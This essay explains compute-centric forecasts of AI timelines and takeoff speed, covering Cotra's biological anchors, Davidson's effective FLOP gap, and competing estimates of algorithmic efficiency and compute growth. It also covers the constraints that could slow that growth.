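# Forecasting AI takeoff from compute, and what the forecasts imply for chip controls

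## What compute is and why forecasts are built on it

Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI systems. Specialised chips supply it, and it is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Compute-centric forecasts take the amount of compute used to train AI as their main variable. Forecasters use the growth of this compute, and estimates of how much human-level AI would require, to project when AI will match human professionals and how quickly it will get there from weaker systems. Governments restrict exports of the same chips, so the forecasts matter for trade and security policy as well as for research.

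Two reports from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supply most of the concepts. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which researchers usually call Bio Anchors, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) built on those estimates to work out how fast AI would improve once it began to help with AI research.

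### Training, experiment and inference compute

Training compute is used to produce a model. Google's PaLM, a large language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP (25 followed by 23 zeros) to train, according to an explainer of Bio Anchors published that year by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Researchers use experiment compute for trial runs that test whether a new idea works. Inference compute, or runtime compute, is used to run the finished model and is needed every time someone uses it.

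Training compute largely determines how capable a model is, while inference compute determines how many copies of it can work at once. A shortage of experiment compute could hold back research even if AI supplied unlimited researchers. On Davidson's best guesses, training takes so much more compute than running a model that by the time anyone could train human-level AI, there would be enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies of it. Developers can also substitute one kind of compute for another. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which having a model generate 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and then pick the best raised performance as much as making the model 30 times larger.

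### Effective compute

Chips are only part of the story, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same model out of fewer operations. Davidson combines the two in one quantity:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical compute

Algorithmic efficiency (he calls it "software") is set to 1 in a base year, here 2020, and doubles when the same result needs half the compute. In his illustration, one FLOP with 2025 algorithms achieves as much as ten with 2020 algorithms, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would count as 10^26 effective FLOP. A laboratory using the 2020 algorithms would need ten times the chips, or ten times as long on the same chips, to produce an equally good model. Forecasters call a factor of ten an order of magnitude, or OOM. The factor of ten here is only an example, and the actual rate at which efficiency rises is disputed.

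### Timelines and takeoff speed

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of capability. Takeoff speed is measured by the time AI takes to pass between two levels. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to be able to do all cognitive work by 2040, but one expects it to manage a fifth of that work in 2025 and the other not until 2038. They share a timeline, but the first expects takeoff to last fifteen years and the second expects two.

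How long takeoff lasts depends on where you start measuring. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Davidson starts earlier, because he thinks the larger disagreement is about the period before human level, when AI is still weaker than people but already has a huge effect. He measures from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate 100%.

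"Readily" means that organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means there must also be enough inference compute to replace everyone who does those tasks. He admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary place to start. A threshold of 5% might reflect a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and half of it goes to human labour, so his 20% corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year.

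Mixing up the two clocks leads to real errors. Davidson's median for his own interval is about three years, whereas his best guess for Bostrom's is less than one. Yet Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey from the research organisation RAND, describe Davidson's takeoff as the time from human-level to substantially superhuman AI. That is Bostrom's interval. (Language models did most of the survey's drafting, by its authors' own account, with people checking.)

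In a January 2023 post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson distinguished capabilities takeoff, which concerns what AI could do, from impact takeoff, which concerns what it is actually used to do. He guessed that capabilities takeoff would last about three years. Going from AI being deployed in 20% of economic tasks to more than 95% would take about ten, provided the AI systems did what people wanted. Slow adoption, resistance from workers and caution account for the difference. Below, "takeoff" means capabilities takeoff unless stated otherwise.

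### Why forecasters chose compute

Compute is measured in FLOPs, which are the same in any laboratory, whereas Epoch AI pointed out that data and algorithms have no standard unit. Compute has also grown fairly steadily, and Epoch AI's 2022 explainer put the increase since 2010 at ten-billion-fold. There is also some reason to think that compute drives progress rather than merely accompanying it. Researchers had proposed many of the methods behind modern AI decades earlier, but those methods became competitive only when there was enough compute to run them at scale.

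Finally, model performance has risen predictably with compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues documented that a model's error, the quantity that training minimises, falls as a power law in the compute, data and parameters (adjustable numbers) that go into it. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues refined these relationships, now called scaling laws, in 2022. If error is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute and α is a small positive constant, each doubling of compute multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−α). This regularity encourages extrapolation, but Sarma and colleagues caution that the relation between this error and general intelligence is unclear.

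A compute forecast can be useful even to someone who doubts that scale alone will produce transformative AI. Training one giant model is an unusually brute-force route, so the date when it becomes affordable is what Epoch AI calls a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI will arrive by any route.

### From Bio Anchors to later models

Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and in what year a project could afford that much. The second question can be answered mostly by extending trends. For the first, she had no transformative model to measure, so she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it.

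There is no single answer to that, hence several anchors. The ones to which Cotra gave most weight treat the future model as a neural network of today's type with processing power similar to the brain's. Their formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which the model takes in as much information as a person does in one second. She centred her estimate of F on 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain. H is the effective horizon length, roughly the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. KP^α is the number of periods of length H that training requires. It grows with P, the number of parameters, while K and α are constants taken from scaling research (this α is not the one above).

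H was her biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback immediately, but one learning to run a long project might need months or years for each lesson. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and the formula's result varies in proportion to H. The table gives Epoch AI's summary of the anchors.

| Anchor | What stands in for training | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
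|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like processing, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to about 30 years | 10^37 | 20% |
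| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Cotra's median date came out at about 2050.

Exponential growth in compute makes a spread of 13 OOMs in the requirement less of a problem for forecasting a date, because a tenfold error moves the date by only a few years. In his 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander reported that dropping every anchor except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. Errors in the assumed growth rates move the date much more.

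Davidson kept Cotra's distribution of training requirements but made progress in algorithms and chips depend on research spending, where Cotra had assumed steady rates of improvement. He also let AI take over a rising share of that research before it reached human level. This required an estimate of how much more effective compute full automation needs than partial automation, which he called the effective FLOP gap. His median date for human-level AI was 2043, and he put the Bio Anchors median at 2053.

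Some later forecasts still use compute but change other parts of the method. Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) drops the comparison with the brain, and its GATE (2025) combines a compute forecast with a model of the whole economy. Other forecasts extrapolate measured AI abilities instead.

### The core assumption and the objections to it

All of this depends on one counterfactual that nobody could have tested. Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, and that later research only lowers the amount. He imagines giving the experts of 2020 that much compute and two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. His median estimate of the amount is 10^36 FLOP, more than 300 billion times the 3 × 10^24 FLOP training run he uses for comparison.

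The assumption simplifies the forecast by treating every discovery only as a multiplier on compute. If S is algorithmic efficiency relative to 2020, the physical compute needed at any later date is 10^36 / S, so a thousandfold gain in efficiency lowers it to 10^33. Human-level AI becomes trainable when the largest training run, which is growing, meets this falling requirement.

Some discoveries may not be representable as efficiency multipliers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the method of Bio Anchors partly because he expected a new paradigm of this kind. Alexander compares such a shift to the invention of the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could by 1920. The objection does not in itself imply later or earlier dates, though Yudkowsky thought that people would look hard for a new paradigm and so get there sooner than Cotra's median.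 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, argues that today's language models can never reach human level because they lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan. If he is right, training runs could pass 10^36 effective FLOP without producing human-level AI. A forecaster can account for that view by assigning some probability to no amount of compute being enough, but the framework provides no way to decide what that probability should be.

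Alexander thinks no such shift had occurred as of 2026 and that the scaling laws had mostly held. The closest was a jump around 2024, when developers began letting models use much more inference compute on each problem, but he considers it too small to count as a new paradigm. His reading of the six years to 2026 seems fair, but it is weaker evidence about later years. The 2024 jump also came from inference compute, which Cotra's training totals leave out.

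Davidson listed among the framework's limitations its reliance on existing methods and its omission of data and training environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives feedback). He could not say whether including these inputs would make the predicted takeoff slower or faster. It would be slower if they took a long time to build up and faster if they did not, and he noted that the supply of high-quality data was not doubling every one to three years as compute-related quantities were. He suggested that a fuller model would let developers make the same progress with either better data or more compute.

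He also assumed that AI improves smoothly with research effort, though he gave about a 6% chance to a sudden jump near human level, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. In his personal forecast, he added about 10% to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because of such jumps. He otherwise lengthened takeoff by about 30% for delays in deployment and tasks such as gathering data. He made these adjustments by eye to account for what he thought the model missed, and nothing in the model tests them.

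### Two measures of what models can do

Effective compute measures what goes into a model, so checking a forecast also requires a measure of what the model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete on its own at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a five-hour horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works. The time horizon is also different from the horizon length in Cotra's formula.

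Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This is useful because individual benchmarks quickly stop distinguishing between strong models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Sarma and colleagues record scores rising from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024, close to the expert level of about 90%.

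## How fast effective compute grows

Forecasters split the effective compute in the largest training run into three factors:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

FLOP per dollar is the amount of computation a dollar buys, and it rises as chips get faster or cheaper. Spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar gives physical compute. Because the factors of effective compute multiply, their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs).

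If physical compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year, or 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs). If efficiency grows 6x instead, effective compute grows 30x a year, or 1.5 OOMs. Gaining four OOMs takes 3.4 years at the first rate and 2.7 at the second. Both efficiency figures come from published estimates, and others run as high as 60x, so most of the uncertainty about effective compute comes from algorithmic efficiency.

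### Physical compute

Analysts estimate a training run's compute from the model's size and the amount of data, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x.

The dashboard also tracks the two factors behind physical compute. Training costs have risen 3.5x a year, and AI chips' performance per dollar has risen 1.49x a year. Multiplying these gives 5.2x, close to the 5x estimated directly from training runs. The agreement is partly luck, because the chip figure covers only the years since 2023. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Even so, on these figures, about three quarters of the growth,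 in OOMs, has come from higher spending and a quarter from better chips.

The trend is much less certain for the past year or so. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 5x growth a year, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute.

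As of October 2026, there appears to be no public estimate of training compute for that year's leading closed models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes data on training compute since 2024 as scarce. Developers may have kept to the trend without disclosing it, or growth may have slowed. The Epoch AI essay leans towards a slowdown, saying that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

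The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than 5x a year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.3x a year for growth in chips overall. Training runs can grow faster than the supply for a while because developers can take a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half.

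A developer can also use a larger share of its own chips for the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. But moving compute to the final run leaves less for testing ideas, which may slow algorithmic progress. Since September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has provided estimates of the compute that five developers use for research, training and inference. These totals give the maximum size of a training run, but not its actual size.

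### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency disagree

Researchers infer gains in algorithmic efficiency from how much less compute later models needed to match the results of earlier ones. The most cited figure, 3x a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper modifies Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law so that each parameter and each unit of data counts for more each year. If N is the number of parameters and Y is the year, the effective model size is N × e^(α(Y − Y₀)), where Y₀ is the base year and α is a fitted rate. The formula for the effective amount of data has the same form.

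The estimate is fitted to models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It also assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the estimate substantially in either direction.

Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates in which the compute requirement halves every six to eight months. One is a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used METR's time horizons to estimate about 3.5x a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

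Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6x using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

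Here k is the capability gained from more compute with the algorithms held fixed, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Estimating k requires families of models that used the same recipe at different sizes, and only three were available, all from Meta's Llama series. Their average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

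Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. Using only the Llama 2 family gives an estimate of 4x a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 family gives 20x. When compute seems to add little capability, the method attributes more of the progress to algorithms. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1x to 50x. The central estimate also rises to 9x if the method tracks the models with the best algorithms at each date rather than the most capable ones.

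The 60x figure instead measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once somebody has reached it. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, the analysis takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The median slope is 16x a year, and a weighted average is about 60x.

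Those slopes range from 2x to 30,000x a year depending on the level, which a critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The critic suspected that two notoriously compute-heavy models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were skewing the results. The post's author reran the analysis without them, and the average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. The critic conceded the point and agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up progress. Some sensitivity to the chosen level is expected. Epoch AI's earlier work on computer vision showed that algorithmic gains look small with an easy threshold but explain almost all the improvement with a hard one.

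A follower can improve faster than a leader because it can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an existing capability, but it doesn't let the leader reach a new one with the compute it has. The 60x figure therefore doesn't belong in a formula for the effective compute of the largest training run, although it matters a good deal for how long a lead lasts.

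| Estimate | What it measures | Rate per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Compute needed for a given time horizon | 3.5x | 2x–37x |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute needed for a given benchmark capability | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Epoch AI essay | Author's best guess, with later training stages included | 10x | 2x–50x |
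| MIRI | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 16x–60x | 2x–200x (around a forecast of 20x) |

The Epoch AI essay's higher guess of 10x allows for post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason or follow instructions. Older estimates mostly leave these stages out, and developers publish too little about the compute they use for them for anyone to measure a trend. On this evidence, 3x to 10x seems defensible for the leader's training run. Combined with 5x growth in physical compute, that means effective compute grows by 1.2 to 1.7 OOMs a year.

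### When efficiency depends on scale

The identity treats the three growth rates as separate, so a forecaster can slow one without changing the others. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They removed innovations from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made a model only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design. Even after they added published estimates for data and other improvements, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

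They found most of the missing gain by varying the size of the models. After 2017, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9x at a modest level of performance to 29x at a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 puts the gain from the switch at 352x. Developers gained another 3.7x by changing how they divided compute between larger models and more data, which also helps more at larger scales. The remaining innovations contributed 2.6x, bringing the total to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain depended on having more compute.

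The consequence for the identity follows from the power law in the previous section. Suppose error falls as C^(−α₁) with the old algorithm and as C^(−α₂) with the new one, where α₂ is larger. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) interprets the finding in this way, as a change in the exponent. Setting the two errors equal shows how much compute the old algorithm would have needed, and therefore the effective compute:

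effective compute ∝ C^(α₂/α₁)

The exponent is greater than 1, so each increase in physical compute raises measured efficiency as well, even if nobody has a new idea.

Gundlach and colleagues give an example with a fixed Transformer design. If its training compute grows 4.1x a year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM appears to grow 1.63x a year, although the algorithm never changes. Effective compute therefore grows by 0.61 + 0.21 = 0.82 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. If compute growth halves to 0.31 OOMs a year, the efficiency gain halves too, and effective compute grows by about 0.41 OOMs. A forecast that treats efficiency as independent of compute would instead give 0.31 + 0.21 = 0.52 OOMs.

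Measured growth also depends on the baseline. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same series of models has a constant 2x advantage. This matters for frameworks that set efficiency to 1 in 2020, because frontier language models were already Transformers by then. The switch to Transformers, the largest item in the reconstruction, therefore can't explain any progress since 2020. Either efficiency has grown more slowly since then than the long-run figures suggest, or the gains have come from things these experiments left out, chiefly better data and post-training.

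Data is a plausible candidate. The Epoch AI essay cites billions of dollars of spending on it by OpenAI and Anthropic, and better data would also explain how capabilities could improve while training compute hardly grew. The experiments were small. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the comparison with LSTMs rests on an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude. The results cast doubt on the assumption of independence, but they don't establish how strong the dependence is at the frontier. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that, for lack of data, their method assumes independence.

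### What could slow the growth

Part of the growth in training compute has come from running the chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time has risen about 1.4x a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029), because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. If training time stopped rising and nothing replaced it, compute growth of 5x a year would drop to about 3.6x. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, if they can get and power them.

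The largest AI data centres draw close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build. Developers must therefore commit in 2026 to much of what they will train on in 2028. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known site, with computing power equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. It expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. On that projection, the largest single site would grow a little over 2x a year, so sustaining 5x annual growth would mean spreading a training run over several sites or using a larger part of each.

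Memory is another constraint. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three companies make nearly all of it. A shortage of this memory limits the number of finished AI chips, however much developers are willing to pay.

Money may be the hardest limit in the long run, because rising spending accounts for most of the growth in physical compute. If spending grows 3.5x a year, a training run that costs $1 billion would cost $150 billion four years later. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has grown about 3x a year, but that outside investors still fund much of their spending, so budgets depend on those investors' expectations. If spending on the largest run levelled off, physical compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, at about 1.5x a year. Even with 3x growth in efficiency,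 effective compute would then gain 0.65 OOMs a year instead of 1.2. Epoch AI thinks present trends are likely to continue through 2030.

### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues turned slower compute growth into a forecast of when AI will manage longer tasks. Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments:

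dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × E^λ

S is algorithmic efficiency and E is experiment compute. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more. When E grows steadily, S settles into growing λ/β times as fast. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the result is:

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1% with the same algorithms. If ε is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. To test whether it is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The results formed a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes over about four OOMs, with ε at roughly 0.45, so ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long.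 The researchers say the evidence fits their theory but isn't decisive, since it comes from only two families and the line flattens slightly at the top.

The forecast is based on a reconstruction of OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 and the company's own spending projections to 2030, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If the flattening is real, the delays would be longer still, with a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arriving seven years late instead of the two years in the main forecast.

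The model assumes that compute is the only input to algorithmic research, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration. Adding human researchers as an input changes the result only slightly, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that did the research themselves could change the result much more, and the delays hold only if a shortage of compute prevents that. The forecast also extrapolates the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025, although METR's researchers had seen signs that it fell to about four months in 2024. At that pace, AI would pass more of the milestones before the slowdown began, which would shorten the delays.

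## How much compute separates partial from full automation

To predict what AI can do from growth in effective compute, a forecaster has to estimate how much compute each level of ability needs. Davidson guesses that with 2020 algorithms, 10^32 FLOP would train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and 10^36 FLOP would train AI that can perform all of them. The ratio between the two, called the effective FLOP gap, is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs), though he thinks anything from about one to eight OOMs is possible.

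Takeoff then lasts roughly as long as it takes to cross the gap:

years of takeoff ≈ effective FLOP gap in OOMs / OOMs gained per year

At the previous section's estimate of 1.2 to 1.7 OOMs a year, each OOM takes seven to ten months. Takeoff could therefore last from seven months, if the gap is one OOM, to almost seven years, if it is eight. This calculation leaves out AI's help with research, which Davidson included in a simulation.

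### Where the figure for full automation comes from

Davidson based his estimate of 10^36 FLOP on Bio Anchors. Cotra's median for transformative AI in that report was 10^35 FLOP, which combined six biological anchors. Davidson raised it tenfold because he expected AI that can do all cognitive work to be harder to build than transformative AI.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second and a person takes a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, the brain performs 10^24 FLOP in that time. Training PaLM took more than that in 2022, and the model was nowhere near human level. Cotra had not expected 10^24 FLOP to be enough, because machine learning needs far more data than a child does. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of reading. She therefore multiplied the 10^24 figure by 1,000. She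 also ruled out amounts of compute so cheap that some company would already have built transformative AI with them, which raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

Cotra's evolution anchor assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the typical animal had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which performs 10^4 FLOP per second. Over the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, that adds up to 10^41 FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* proposes 1.79 × 10^40 instead, a small change on this scale. Cotra thought researchers could probably do better than natural selection, which had larger populations than it needed and only a noisy signal of which animals were fitter.

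The neural-network anchors start from a model that performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. Cotra looked at how much work each parameter does in existing networks and settled on about 30 operations a second. That implies 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The amount of training then depends mostly on how long the model waits for feedback. Typical waits of 32 seconds, nine hours and one year give medians of 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP. (The summary by Epoch AI tabulated earlier has 10^32 and 10^37 for the short and long horizons, with weights of 15% and 20%. Cotra's own report gives them 20% and 15%.)

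Ajeya Cotra's genome anchor keeps the long wait for feedback but cuts the number of parameters to 750 million, one for each byte of the human genome. She was sceptical of it because, if it were right, about $2 million should have been enough to train a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person does, and nobody had trained one.

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, found a weakness that affects most of these figures. Cotra had to judge how much less efficient the algorithms of 2020 were than the brain, and she did so largely by comparing human technology with nature, for example dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Forecasters, however, count later efficiency gains from 2020. If the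 estimate actually describes the algorithms of 2010 or 2030, and efficiency improves 3x a year, the requirement is wrong by nearly five OOMs.

### What 20% of cognitive tasks means

Davidson weights each task by the share of all earnings in 2020 that was paid for it. A cognitive task is anything that the brain does or that someone could do remotely, so it includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the manual repair. AI can "readily" perform a task only if taking it over would require no more than a year of reorganisation.

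The gap covers only the compute needed to train the AI. Davidson assumed there would usually be enough compute to run it too, and he left the running cost out of the definition because it looked small. A chip that rented for $1 an hour performed about 10^14 FLOP per second, so matching the brain's 10^15 would cost about $10 an hour.

The size of the gap also depends on the fairly arbitrary choice of 20% as the starting point. A lower starting point would widen the gap without any change in how AI develops.

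### The evidence for four OOMs

Nobody had trained AI at either level, so Davidson relied on indirect evidence. The full version of his study, *Takeoff speeds report*, gives his estimate from each kind of evidence, along with a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Implied gap (OOMs) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | Lowers that limit to about 9 | 3 |
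| Differences between kinds of task | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Progress within one kind of task | About 5 | 3 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Brain size in animals | About 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |
| Long-horizon training | More than 5 | 2 |

He combined these by judgement, not with a formula. He thought a gap much below two orders of magnitude was inconsistent with how AI had improved with scale, and one much above five was inconsistent with how intelligence varies with brain size.

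AI in 2022 plainly couldn't do 20% of cognitive work, so the compute gap between 20% and full automation must be smaller than the distance from the largest training run of the time, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to 10^36 FLOP. This sets an upper limit of 11.5 OOMs. Davidson judged, from his experience with language models and the research on scaling, that a run 300 times larger, at 10^27 FLOP, would still fall short of 20%, which lowers the limit to nine OOMs.

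He also tried extrapolating from AI's economic value. Suppose AI in 2022 could do 1% of cognitive work and this doubled with each OOM of training compute. It would not reach 20% until after 3 × 10^28 FLOP, which would leave at most 7.5 OOMs. He had little confidence in the market estimates behind this calculation. (His summary attaches the 7.5 to the run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, apparently by mistake.)

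GPT-3 used about 100 times the training compute of GPT-2. Davidson assumed that its algorithms were also three times as efficient, making the whole step about 2.5 orders of magnitude. He then guessed that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more improvements of that size, or five orders of magnitude, to do all of them. People who have used both models can judge for themselves how big the step was, but converting that impression into a share of the world's paid work is much harder, and Davidson had no measurements to help him.

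Davidson also arrived at five OOMs by comparing benchmarks. Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the scores of GPT models and found that they would master the easiest tests four or five OOMs before the hardest. Davidson reduced this to three, partly because newer training methods get more out of each OOM. He then added two as a guess about work that nobody had tested, since real work is more varied than benchmarks, whose designers choose problems that suit current models.

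In Go, AI can be compared directly with people, and the resulting estimate is much smaller. An intermediate amateur and the world's best player are about 2,800 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength. Each doubling of training compute for DeepMind's AlphaGo added 300 to 700 points, so four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude, would close that gap. Davidson treated this as an underestimate because tasks in the economy differ from one another far more than games of Go do.

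Studies of people suggest that a brain 10% larger might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 successive increases of 10% (1.1^24 ≈ 10), which would add roughly 110 points. Davidson thought that going from an IQ of 45 to 155 would be enough to cross the gap between partial and full automation. If AI models benefit from size as brains do, a model ten times larger would cross it too. Training compute rises with the square of model size, because a larger model does more computation on each piece of data and also needs more data. The larger model would therefore take 100 times the compute, or two orders of magnitude more.

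Other assumptions make the gap even smaller. People with larger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from, so a brain ten times larger uses only ten times the compute over a lifetime, which makes the gap one OOM. Covering only the range from IQ 70 to 125 halves the gap again, to half an OOM.

Comparisons with animals give a wider range of estimates. Chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of ours, and allowing for better "software" in humans, the gap is one or two orders of magnitude of training compute. If rats could do a fifth of human cognitive work when selected for it, the gap would be four to six orders of magnitude. Davidson found the chimpanzee comparison more plausible.

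The calculation for people extrapolates far beyond its data. Human brains differ in size by much less than a factor of ten, and nothing shows that the same gain would continue for 24 steps. IQ scores rank people against one another, so 110 points may not measure a fixed amount of ability. In his summary, Davidson called the extrapolation heroic.

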